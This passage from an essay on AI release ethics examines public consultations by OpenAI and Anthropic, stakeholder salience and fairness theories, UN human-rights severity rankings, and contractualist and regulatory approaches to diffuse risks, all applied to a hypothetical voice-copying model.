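The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed amendments and reviewed these internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without checking the final wording with participants. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025),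 a consultancy's summary, describes this as a clarification about political content for broad audiences. The proposals OpenAI did not adopt would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults.

The survey changed only the rules for a model's answers. Those rules affect which requests a model refuses, so they overlap with the choice of safeguards, one of the eight choices in a release policy. The survey did not affect the other seven. Participants could rank four answers, but had no way to object to the model being available or to say who should have it.

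OpenAI later reused the results in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the participants' criteria for 986 prompts as a dataset for researchers studying how models behave. The full version keeps around 15,000 criteria, including contradictory ones. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

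For example, the full version has two criteria on religion for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one, the model should include relevant Islamic context, and under the other, it should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it. The short version is easier to apply but omits both, so a reader would not know that participants had disagreed about religion. A developer that summarised a consultation on release in the same way could lose the objections of a small group with a great deal at stake.

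### Anthropic's surveys of the public

In an earlier experiment in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* records 1,127 statements from participants and 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic condensed these into 75 principles on which it could train a model. About half the ideas overlapped with the 58 principles Anthropic had written for its Claude models, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

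Participants could add their own statements, which gave them more freedom than OpenAI's participants had, but the task still restricted them to the chatbot's behaviour. Nearly all the principles begin "Choose the response that", which cannot express an objection to releasing the chatbot. Some principles protect non-users, such as one that favours the response least likely to harm "the user or anyone else", but these also apply only to what the chatbot writes.

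The company's more recent survey was much larger. For the first Anthropic Public Record, published in June 2026, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people in the United States in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents came from YouGov's online panel, so the survey left out people who are not online. It also left out children under 16 and everyone in other countries, though Anthropic plans to extend it abroad. Unlike the company's separate study of 81,000 Claude users, it included people who do not use AI.

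Including people who do not use AI made a difference. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all. The 6% who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list, and much less likely to favour slowing or stopping AI development. A developer that consulted only its users would underestimate the opposition to what it does. It would judge support for regulation more accurately, since 74% of these heavy users wanted the government involved, against 71% of all respondents.

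Anthropic did not name any change to a model or a release that resulted from the survey. It called its recently announced policy proposals relevant to the findings. One would give governments the authority to block or recall dangerous AI deployments. It concerns release, but it is a proposal to governments, and Anthropic did not claim that the survey had prompted it. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), published a month later, Anthropic invited the public to send in questions and promised to track and report what it does in response. Those reports could eventually show whether public input has any effect.

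General attitudes would be a poor basis for a release decision. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% of respondents put prioritising safety over growth among their top three answers. A developer can't tell from this whether to publish the weights of a voice-copying model or offer it only to speech clinics, because supporters of either option could say they put safety first. The survey also raises doubt about who should decide, since only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts.

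### Token participation and missed harms

Critics argue that consultation often serves to legitimise decisions a company has already made, which some call "participation-washing". Ajmani and colleagues cite a review that found many projects trying to correct participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Kallina and colleagues discuss an earlier review of 80 academic articles, which found that most projects gave stakeholders no power over the main objectives. Companies may well do worse, because they face more commercial pressure than academic projects.

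OpenAI's and Anthropic's surveys fit part of this description. Both companies chose the questions, analysed the answers and decided what to do about them. OpenAI also said that a key goal was to make its decisions about model behaviour more legitimate, but accepted that a largely automated process might not make them legitimate enough. None of this shows bad faith. OpenAI published its data and its method's weaknesses, which it would have had less reason to do if it only wanted good publicity. But participants had no way to make OpenAI act on their answers.

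Defenders of consultation reply that affected people know about harms that developers would miss. In one study cited by Ajmani and colleagues, researchers better understood the likely shortcomings of a child-welfare algorithm after including parents in its design. In a smaller example from OpenAI's survey, a researcher read participants' comments on one conversation and inferred that they would value a response that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's automated analysis had missed this.

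The two arguments are compatible. The practitioner whose managers cared only about publicity found a real harm by talking to people, but his company did little about it. Evidence that consultation uncovers harms is a reason to consult people, but it doesn't show that companies change their plans as a result.

OpenAI's dispute with its advisors over erotica is a useful test of whether consultation changes release decisions. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers to advise the company on healthy interactions with AI. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council's eight members unanimously warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would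 find ways to access the erotica. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI continued work on the feature despite the warning.

Up to that point, the case supports the critics. But OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely in March 2026, and the warning about minors had proved well founded, since the company's age check at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The timing doesn't establish that the council's advice led to the hold, because staff and investors had objected too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) adds that OpenAI was turning towards business customers, and that in testing it had struggled to remove references to bestiality and incest. Without the council,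 OpenAI might still have dropped the feature, and it could have found the fault in its age check through ordinary testing.

The council consisted of experts and included none of the teenagers who might get past the age check. So even a clear success would have been evidence for taking expert advice, and only indirectly for consulting the people affected.

A developer could make its consultation easier to judge. Before choosing how to release the voice-copying model, it could present the options it is actually considering (speech clinics only, hosted access for vetted users, or open weights) to patients, voice actors, bank fraud teams and people who have already lost money to impersonators. It could publish in advance which findings would lead it to drop an option, and afterwards explain what it decided. Outsiders could then see whether the answers changed its decision. People not yet born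 could take part only through someone who speaks on their behalf.

The consultation might still produce contradictory answers, as OpenAI's did. The survey found support for a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, but the council unanimously opposed the feature. They may have differed partly because survey participants judged the responses without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence. If participants had considered both and still wanted the feature, OpenAI would have had to decide whether adult users' wishes outweighed the risk to minors, and neither the survey nor the council's advice included a rule for making that decision.

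## Whose claims come first?

When stakeholders want incompatible things, as OpenAI's survey participants and its advisory council did over erotica, a developer needs a rule for deciding whose claims come first. The best-known ranking in management theory describes how managers behave. They give priority to groups that seem powerful, legitimate and urgent. This is a poor guide to what a developer should do, because it favours people who can already make themselves heard. Two alternatives have a moral basis. One gives priority to people who contribute to the firm, and the other, found in the UN's principles on business and human rights, to people who face the gravest harm.

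### Power, legitimacy and urgency

*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) uses three attributes to explain which stakeholders managers prioritize. A group has power if it can get the firm to do something the firm would not otherwise do, through force, money or symbols such as prestige. It has legitimacy if people generally see its actions as proper by the norms of their society. Its claim is urgent if the group finds delay unacceptable and regards the claim as critical.

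A group can have any combination of these three attributes. Leaving out groups that have none, this gives 2³ − 1 = 7 types of stakeholder. The examples below apply these types to the hypothetical voice-copying model.

| Type | Attributes | Example | Predicted salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A broadcaster with a huge audience that has shown no interest in the model | Low |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | A linguistics department that would like free access | Low |
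| Demanding | Urgency | A user who writes every day to demand a free lifetime subscription | Low |
| Dominant | Power and legitimacy | Paying customers with large contracts | Moderate |
| Dependent | Legitimacy and urgency | A woman whose relatives are getting fake calls in her voice | Moderate |
| Dangerous | Power and urgency | A thief who has copied the weights and threatens to publish them | Moderate |
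| Definitive | All three | A government that orders the developer to halt a release | High |

The model's main prediction is that a group's salience rises with the number of attributes managers believe it has. Managers can be wrong about which attributes a group has, and so can the group itself. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of people living beside a nuclear plant that is about to melt down. These residents have a serious claim on the plant, but they may not press it because they don't know about the danger.

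Anyone with a recording online has a legitimate claim not to be impersonated, but before a release this scattered public has no joint power, and most of its members don't know the model exists. A manager would probably see only their legitimacy, which makes them discretionary stakeholders, like the linguistics department. Mitchell and colleagues write that there is "absolutely no pressure on managers" to deal with such groups, though a firm may choose to help them through philanthropy. Once the fake calls start, the people affected become dependent stakeholders, but they still need someone to act for them.

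Groups can also gain attributes. After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, local residents had urgent and legitimate claims on Exxon but little power to enforce them. They gained it when the state government and the courts took up their case. Voice actors can gain power without outside help. An actor who finds her voice in an advertisement is a dependent stakeholder, but a union that can strike or sue adds power to her claim and makes her group definitive. Paying customers already have power and legitimacy, so a deadline, such as a contract renewal in the week of the release, is enough to make them definitive by adding urgency.

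### How well the model predicts

The first large test supported the main prediction. Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld (1999), in *Who matters to CEOs?*, used data from the chief executives of 80 large American firms and found a strong relationship between the three attributes and salience. They found no link between salience and financial performance, so the study does not support the idea that firms earn more by giving stakeholders higher priority.

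The chief executives supplied the data themselves, so an executive who already regarded a group as important may have described it as powerful and legitimate for that reason. The pattern may also differ in other kinds of firm. Burton and Goldsby (2005), in *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance*, essentially repeated the study with managers of small businesses, and their results only partly matched the original.

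Later research mostly agrees that the attributes matter, but not on how much each one matters. Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit (2019) reviewed 57 articles in *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition*. They report that Agle and colleagues found urgency to be one of the best predictors of salience, whereas Parent and Deephouse found that power mattered most, followed by urgency and then legitimacy. Among the types of power, control over money and other resources had the greatest effect. If that holds for AI developers, a large customer would usually come before a fraud victim, although simply counting attributes gives each of them two.

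A study by Mattingly, also in the review, suggests that attention can take different forms. Firms cooperated more with stakeholders who had power and legitimacy, and communicated with those who had urgency. A developer that behaved the same way might answer a fraud victim's email promptly but change the product only for its customers.

There is much less evidence on how salience changes over time. Many studies describe stakeholders gaining or losing attributes, but Khurram and colleagues found only one that tested the relationship statistically as it changed, and two of them had written it. The account of voice actors gaining priority through a union is therefore plausible but rests mainly on case studies.

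### Disputes about the attributes

Neville, Bell and Whitwell published the most thorough critique in 2011. They argued that urgency does not help to identify stakeholders, because an urgent demand alone gives nobody a stake in the firm. On their view, the user who wants a free lifetime subscription would not be a stakeholder, however insistently he asked. They also objected to treating each attribute as either present or absent. For example, a government that can ban a developer's model has more power over the developer than one that can only fine it. Mitchell and colleagues had accepted this second point in 1997, calling the simplification a first step.

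Sociologists distinguish pragmatic legitimacy, which a group earns by being useful, from moral legitimacy, which depends on whether people judge it to be right. Neville and colleagues' third argument was that the model should include only moral legitimacy, because a group that is useful to the firm can usually withhold what it provides, and that ability already counts as power in the model. Under the original definition, a cloud company that rents computers to the developer might count as both legitimate and powerful because of the same contract. Khurram and colleagues only partly agree, and would keep the part of pragmatic legitimacy that reflects a group's honesty and trustworthiness.

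Other critics separate the legitimacy of a claim from that of the group making it, as Eesley and Lenox did in 2006. This is useful for release decisions because a claim can be weaker or stronger than the group's reputation suggests. A rival developer that asks regulators to stop an open-weights release because the model could be used for fraud may want to protect its own sales, but the people who would lose their savings have the same claim whoever raises it.

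Ali's 2017 revision bears most directly on the scattered public. He proposed adding organisation as an attribute, because managers may overlook a group that has a legitimate claim but no collective voice. This probably makes the model a better description of how managers behave. But as a rule for what they should do, it would make matters worse for people whose voices strangers might copy, since those people cannot organise before they know who is in the group.

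### Why a prediction is not a duty

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that they were explaining which stakeholders managers do pay attention to, not arguing that managers should pay attention to any particular class. Agle and colleagues, two of whom had helped devise the model, concluded from their own results that stakeholder theory needed more work on its moral side.

The 1997 paper does make it easy to confuse the two. It describes the groups with at least one attribute as those managers should pay attention to, and it suggests that managers could use the model to deal with competing interests. Mitchell and colleagues also had a moral reason for including power. A hostile group can disrupt a firm so badly that the firm can no longer meet anyone's legitimate claims, so managers have to watch powerful groups to protect the others. That is a good reason to prepare for the thief who threatens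 to publish the weights, but not a reason to let the thief's wishes count in the release decision.

If developers use the model to decide what they owe people, those without power are at a disadvantage whatever their injury. They can have at most two of the three attributes, so they can't reach the highest level unless a government, court or union uses its power on their behalf. If they don't know about the risk, they may have only one. A developer that followed the ranking would deal with a customer's complaint about price before a stranger's risk of losing her savings, because the customer can leave and the stranger has no power over the developer.

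The ranking can also be self-confirming. Khurram and colleagues cite Harvey and Schaefer's finding that groups were less likely to press claims on a company if its managers did not think they had the attributes. A developer that ignores fraud victims may therefore hear little from them and conclude from their silence that the problem is small.

Managers' values may also change the ranking. Jones, Felps and Bigley describe five kinds of corporate culture, ranging from pure self-interest to concern for all stakeholders, and argue that a firm's culture would alter the model's predictions. According to Khurram and colleagues, the three expected moral legitimacy to affect salience more in firms that care about others, and power to affect it more in self-interested firms. Two developers could therefore agree on every attribute of every group and still rank the groups differently because of their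 cultures. Each would still have to ask whether its culture is a good one.

Replacing social legitimacy with moral legitimacy, as Neville and colleagues suggest, would rule out claims that are popular but wrong. But as long as salience also rises with power, a powerful group will still rank above an equally deserving group without power. A moral ranking needs some account of what makes one legitimate claim stronger than another.

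### Fairness to those who contribute

Robert Phillips, a business ethicist, bases such an account on cooperation. An organisation that voluntarily accepts benefits from people owes them fair treatment in return, so its stakeholders include at least its investors, employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. In *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory* (2004), Phillips calls these groups normative stakeholders. He calls groups that can merely help or harm the organisation, such as competitors and the media, derivative stakeholders. Managers have to consider them, but only for the sake of the organisation and its normative stakeholders.

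Phillips gives normative stakeholders moral precedence over derivative ones. Among normative stakeholders, each group's share of the results and say in decisions should be proportional to its contribution. He accepts that this rule is hard to apply, because nobody can easily compare an investor's money with an employee's skill or a customer's loyalty. He says no algorithm settles the matter.

Phillips also distinguishes a group's moral priority from the time managers spend on it. Someone may spend more waking hours at work than with their family and still put the family first. Similarly, the developer of the voice-copying model might have ten people tracking fraudsters and one answering patients' letters, without owing the fraudsters anything.

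The fairness principle serves voice actors better than salience does. If the developer trained its model on their recordings, it benefited from their work and owes them something even if they have no union. How much it owes them is less clear, since one actor may have supplied a few hours out of many thousands. A strictly proportional rule would give that actor very little say compared with a company that had invested a billion dollars.

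Fraud victims gain almost nothing from Phillips's distinction between normative and derivative stakeholders. A pensioner who has never used the model has contributed nothing to the developer, so she is not a normative stakeholder, and she lacks the power that would make her a derivative one. But Phillips holds that obligations to stakeholders add to ordinary morality rather than replace it. The developer therefore still has a duty not to help someone defraud her, even if she is missing from the stakeholder map, because that duty comes from a moral rule that applies to everybody.

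### Ranking by the severity of harm

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the people affected have any relationship with them. A company should address all the harm it is involved in. If it can't do so all at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to put right if it waited.

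Severity has three dimensions:

- scale, or how grave the harm is;
- scope, or how many people it affects;
- remediability, or how far anyone can restore those people to the position they were in before.

Ranking claims by severity does not take influence on the company into account. A fake sexual recording in a schoolgirl's voice would rank high because it is a serious violation that nobody can undo once it has spread. A stolen pension can be just as grave for the person who loses it, but a bank may be able to refund the money. Annoyance at having to wait for access would rank very low, even for the developer's largest customer. Switching from salience to severity therefore moves people with no influence from near the bottom of the list to near the top, without changing any entry on the map.

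The company's responsibility then depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help remedy the damage. If the harm is only linked to its products through someone else, it should use whatever leverage it has over that person. A developer has leverage over a fraudster who uses a hosted model, but almost none over one who uses open weights. This is a reason to prefer hosted access when severe misuse is likely.

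The Guiding Principles are less helpful about benefits because they concern harm to people's enjoyment of their rights. A patient who never receives a synthetic voice is usually no worse off than before, so she would rank below the fraud victims or not appear at all, even though a voice might change her life more than the fraud changes theirs. She would have a much stronger case if she already relied on the model and the developer withdrew it. The principles also rule out a common defence of risky releases. A company cannot offset a failure to respect some people's rights by promoting other people's, so a developer could not excuse careless safeguards by pointing to the patients it had helped.

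### What OECD and UN guidance adds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned these principles into a six-step procedure in its 2018 guidance on due diligence: adopt a policy, identify the harms, stop or prevent them, track the results, report on them, and provide a remedy where appropriate. In 2023 the OECD revised its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to cover the development, sale, licensing and use of technology, so the procedure now covers both the release of an AI model and its use by customers.

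The OECD also asks companies to consider likelihood as well as severity when deciding what to address first, though severity remains the main factor for human rights. Each government that has signed up to the Guidelines must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies. This office cannot force a developer to change a release, because the Guidelines do not bind companies. But a charity could bring a complaint on behalf of fraud victims who have no contract with the developer and could not afford to sue.

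The UN Human Rights Office applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies through its B-Tech Project. In 2023 the project published a taxonomy of the risks of generative AI, arranged by the human right at stake. Developers can use it to start from rights rather than from a list of technical faults. For example, a model's ability to reproduce any speaker's voice may affect one person's privacy and another's participation in an election. The Guiding Principles also ask companies to consult people who may be affected or, where they cannot, to turn to independent experts and human rights defenders.

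### Where severity does not decide

Severity clearly ranks one harm above another only when the first is at least as bad on all three dimensions and worse on at least one. When each harm is worse on a different dimension, the Guiding Principles provide no rule for weighing the dimensions against each other.

Suppose dissidents in a repressive country use the voice-copying model to publish testimony without revealing their own voices. The developer learns that fraudsters are using it too, and considers checking every user's identity. The checks would protect thousands of people from losing their savings. But if the government obtained the records, it could imprison or kill a few dozen dissidents. The harm to the dissidents is graver and harder to remedy, while the fraud affects far more people. Both harms are severe, and the developer needs a further rule to decide which to prevent.

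A developer could look for a way out of the conflict, for example by letting a trusted organisation vouch for dissidents without passing on their names. The Guiding Principles encourage this because, under them, companies should address every harm and use severity only to decide where to start. Releasing open weights often leaves no room for this approach, since a developer can't publish the weights, deal with the gravest misuse and then turn to the next one.

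Claims are also hard to rank when nobody knows how likely the harm is. For example, someone might use a copied voice to fake a general's order and start a war, which would do enormous and irreversible harm. If only severity counted, the developer could never release the model, and the same reasoning would stop many ordinary technologies. Considering likelihood as well would require an estimate that past incidents can't supply and a threshold below which the developer may ignore a risk. The OECD's guidance tells companies to consider likelihood but does not set that threshold.

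Even for a familiar harm such as fraud, scope depends on how many people the release would affect. The developer has to estimate that number before the release, when it cannot identify any of those people.

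## How can large and unidentifiable populations be counted?

A developer can count people it cannot name by estimating how many face a risk and how likely each of them is to suffer harm. Deciding how that estimate should affect a decision is harder. When a risk is spread over a whole country, each person's share may be too small for anyone to have a strong complaint in advance, even though someone is almost certain to die. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts matters more. Safety regulators set numerical limits on such risks, and some researchers want similar limits for AI.

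### Too many people, no names, or very small harms

A group can be too large to consult even when the developer knows who is in it. An electoral roll names most adults in a country, but no company can discuss a release with all of them. A representative survey largely solves this problem.

In other cases the group is small, but nobody can say in advance who will be in it. Suppose pranksters in a country of 200 million use the hypothetical voice-copying model to make hoax emergency calls, and the resulting ambulance delays kill twenty people a year. A random sample of 1,000 residents has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of the twenty, and a respondent who was one of them would not know it.

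A harm can also be too small for any one person to notice. If everyone in the country spent ten seconds longer each week checking that a caller is genuine, together they would lose more than 550,000 hours a week. The developer could identify and survey these people, but each would have almost nothing to report.

### Twenty deaths among 200 million people

The hoax calls give each resident a 1 in 10 million chance of dying in a given year. The expected number of deaths is the population multiplied by the individual risk:

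200,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 20

If the deaths are independent of each other, the chance that nobody dies in a given year is about two in a billion. But the risk to any one resident is tiny. Someone with forty years left to live loses, on average, about two minutes of life to each year's risk, and might accept that for a small convenience. A stakeholder map could therefore accurately record the public's stake as either negligible or twenty lives.

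The choice between them matters most for contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. As Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the theory holds that an act is right only if the agent can justify it to each person under a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own complaints count, and they can't be added together. Someone who can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache should therefore save Ann. The theory suits stakeholder analysis because it gives each person their own claim, but it needs a further rule for risks because the size of a person's complaint depends on when it is measured.

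On the ex ante view, a person's complaint depends on their prospects before the event, so a small chance of death gives only a weak complaint. On the ex post view, it depends on the losses people will have suffered once the event is over. Scanlon originally held the ex post view, and Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* lists Sophia Reibetanz among the view's other defenders.

The ex post view allows some risky activities. In a passage quoted in *Risks and impositions*, a post on a philosophy forum, Scanlon considers a principle that allows risky projects if the people running them take a certain level of care. Someone who is seriously injured anyway has an obvious reason to reject this principle, but people who benefit from the projects may have good reason to reject a stricter one. For the voice-copying model, much would depend on what the developer had done to prevent hoaxes,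 such as blocking calls to emergency numbers.

Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, observes that contractualism seems well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept a risk of harm that nobody could inflict on them directly. However, it is difficult to say what makes harm direct. A developer that releases the model foresees twenty deaths but does not intend them, and Lenman finds it hard to justify giving moral weight to the difference between foreseeing and intending.

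### The case for judging risks in advance

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view. In an example that Rüger discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will probably die. Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whose names the doctors already know.

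Vaccine 1 is best when judged ex post, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick chooses Vaccine 2. Suppose that for one child, Ann, a full life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors could tell each child that they had acted in his or her best interest. They could not say this to the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 would certainly fail. According to Rüger, Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

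The argument is most persuasive when the people who bear a risk also benefit from it, but an AI release often benefits some people and puts others at risk. Suppose the voice-copying model would certainly restore a voice to 1,000 patients, but the developer can't find a way to provide it without also enabling the hoax calls. Each patient has a large claim in favour of release, and each member of the public has a complaint against it based on a 1 in 10 million risk. The ex ante view supports release. On the ex post view, the strongest complaint belongs to someone who dies waiting for an ambulance, and it outweighs a patient's complaint about having no synthetic voice. Two developers with the same map could therefore make opposite decisions, depending on which view they take.

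Rüger's main objection to the ex ante view concerns ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes a bystander choose where to shoot. The villain can fire at the one box made of ordinary glass and kill the hostage inside, or fire at the other 25, whose occupants would survive behind thicker glass but with minor, permanent disfigurements. If the bystander can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that he should save her. If the boxes are opaque and disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. The ex ante view then recommends letting one hostage die, and Rüger cannot see why hiding the hostages should make this right.

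The objection is serious for developers because they partly control what they know. If a developer investigated who depends most on fast ambulances, it might find that people with severe allergies in remote villages face a risk hundreds of times higher than the average, and so have much stronger complaints. A developer that never investigated could keep claiming that everybody faced a risk of 1 in 10 million. Frick would allow people to act without more information when it would cost too much to obtain, provided they can justify their spending limit. This condition is reasonable and would require a developer to explain why it had not investigated.

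*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. A developer could tell a bereaved family that the release was justifiable when it made the decision, but it would need a different principle to explain why it should also pay them.

### Identified and statistical lives

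A statistical life is a life that a decision is expected to save or end, although nobody knows whose. Many people care more about saving someone they can identify. Rüger doubts that this tendency has any moral significance, but Frick argues that contractualism often supports saving the identifiable person.

In Frick's example, a miner called Jones is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and each of the others would gain only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk.

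Rüger replies that this argument favours Jones because his claim is stronger, not because anyone knows his name. The difference matters to developers because a patient who writes to them about losing her voice is easier to care about than a future victim of a hoax call. But her letter does not strengthen her claim, and a thousand other patients who never wrote have the same claim.

With 1,000 other miners instead of 100, rescuing Jones would lead to twenty expected deaths, as many as in the hoax calls case. Even Frick accepts that, above some number of expected deaths, the money should go on safety, and he says contractualism must then be supplemented with a principle about people's overall well-being. Rüger considers this an ad hoc repair that defenders of the ex post view could use just as easily.

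Fried (2012) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many principles contractualists have proposed seem to be aggregation, or adding up harms to different people, under a different name. This would not make the principles wrong, but a developer that adopted one could no longer claim to have avoided aggregation.

### Harms nobody notices

Derek Parfit argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) that people should not ignore effects too small to perceive. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each turn a dial that puts a different victim in agony. In a second version, described in Sanchez's blog post, each torturer's dial increases the current to all thousand victims by too little for any of them to feel. The victims end up in the same agony, and Parfit holds that the torturers act just as wrongly, although each could truthfully say that nobody noticed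 what he did.

The conclusion has more support than the reasoning behind it. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore such acts but finds Parfit's three main arguments highly questionable. One of them depends on the claim that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. Parfit later abandoned a related claim, writing in *What We Together Do* (1988) that he had been mistaken to think people sometimes need to consider the effects of what they do together. He still had to explain what each torturer does wrong individually.

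The example applies most clearly when small effects accumulate on the same people. Suppose a hundred developers release voice models, and each model slightly increases the number of scam calls a pensioner receives. She never notices the effect of any single release, but eventually she stops answering the phone, even when her doctor calls. Each developer could accurately record on its map that its own model had no noticeable effect on her.

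The time spent checking calls is different because each resident loses ten seconds a week, or about nine minutes a year. The total is 550,000 hours a week, but no one person bears it. A contractualist can say that no individual has a serious complaint, so the total should not outweigh a patient's need for a voice.

*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), a philosophy blog post, presents Parfit's reply to this kind of argument. Suppose people always prefer giving one person an extra year of life to giving any number of others an extra minute each. If a community of a million people makes this choice a million times, with a different person gaining the year each time, everyone gains a year but forgoes almost a million minutes (about 1.9 years). Everyone would have lived longer under the opposite policy.

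This is a good reason for a developer to judge its release policy as a whole, since it makes many similar decisions. But the calculation assumes that everyone receives the large benefit at some point. If patients without speech gain every time and the same members of the public always lose a few seconds, repeating the choice does not make everyone worse off.

### Substitutes for names

A developer can still describe the people it cannot identify. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide to how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions about risk, recommends assessing the danger to a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as whoever is most exposed. For radiation from a nuclear site, assessors use three such people, whose habits would give them the highest realistic doses. Residents can then compare their own lives with these descriptions.

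The method also makes it harder to hide a danger in an average. HSE gives the example of an employer that regularly dismisses and replaces workers so that none is exposed for long. The hypothetical person's exposure stays the same, so replacing workers doesn't lower the assessed risk. For the voice-copying model, one hypothetical person might have a severe allergy and live an hour from the nearest hospital. Another might live alone and have a daughter whose voice is easy to find online.

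A sample of the public can show how much risk people would accept in return for what benefits, but it cannot identify the twenty people who will die. An ambulance service could advocate for people who will need emergency help, since it knows how delays affect them and could ask for safeguards they would probably want. But those people have not chosen the service to represent them, and it may also care about its own budget. A numerical limit on risk can protect these people even if nobody speaks for them.

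### Limits on individual and societal risk

An individual limit caps the risk to any one person. For members of the public, HSE generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. People may tolerate a risk between the two if the organisation responsible keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls these figures guidelines, but Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, report that industry widely uses HSE's document to set such boundaries.

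The risk from the hoax calls would fall well within the broadly acceptable range, since 1 in 10 million is a tenth of the lower figure, but the calls would still kill about twenty people a year. HSE accepts that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total across a population. It also expects organisations to take reasonably practicable precautions even when a risk is broadly acceptable.

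A societal limit covers accidents that kill many people at once. Regulators often draw it as an FN-curve, which shows how frequently accidents may kill N or more people. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more often than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

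The number of people who die at once can change while each person's risk stays the same. We can compare the hoax calls with the earlier example of a faked order from a general, assuming that the resulting war would kill all 200 million residents.

| | Hoax calls | Faked order |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's yearly risk of death | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 20 | 20 |
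| Chance that anyone dies in a given year | Almost certain | 1 in 10 million |
| Yearly chance of an event that kills 50 or more | Close to zero | 1 in 10 million |

Both would satisfy HSE's 50-death figure, because 1 in 10 million is far below 1 in 5,000. To separate a disaster that kills 50 people from one that kills millions, a regulator needs the rest of the curve. It could require accidents that kill ten times as many people to be ten times rarer. If F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, the rule that matches HSE's figure is:

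F(N) ≤ 0.01/N

This permits an accident killing 1,000 or more people once in 100,000 years, and one killing 200 million once in 20 billion years. The faked order and the hoax calls would each exceed the limit by a factor of 2,000. The hoax calls cause twenty single deaths a year, where the curve allows one a century. The factor is the same in both cases because this curve gives one event that kills a thousand people the same weight as a thousand events that kill one each. A regulator that considers a catastrophe worse than the same number of scattered deaths would use a steeper curve.

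Neither result shows that a developer should withhold the model. HSE designed its criterion for individual industrial sites and warns that it may not suit even the risk of a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A limit for a product that a whole country uses would need its own justification.

### Risk limits for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes setting limits on the likelihood and severity of harm from the most capable AI models. Whether a model exceeds such a risk threshold depends on what it can do, as with a capability threshold, but also on how many people would misuse it and how well others could defend themselves.

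They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is too much, then trace how a model could cause harm, and identify the abilities at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without more safeguards. For hoax calls, the developer might find that the danger rises sharply once a model can answer a dispatcher's questions without delay. It would test for that ability before release and add safeguards if the model had it.

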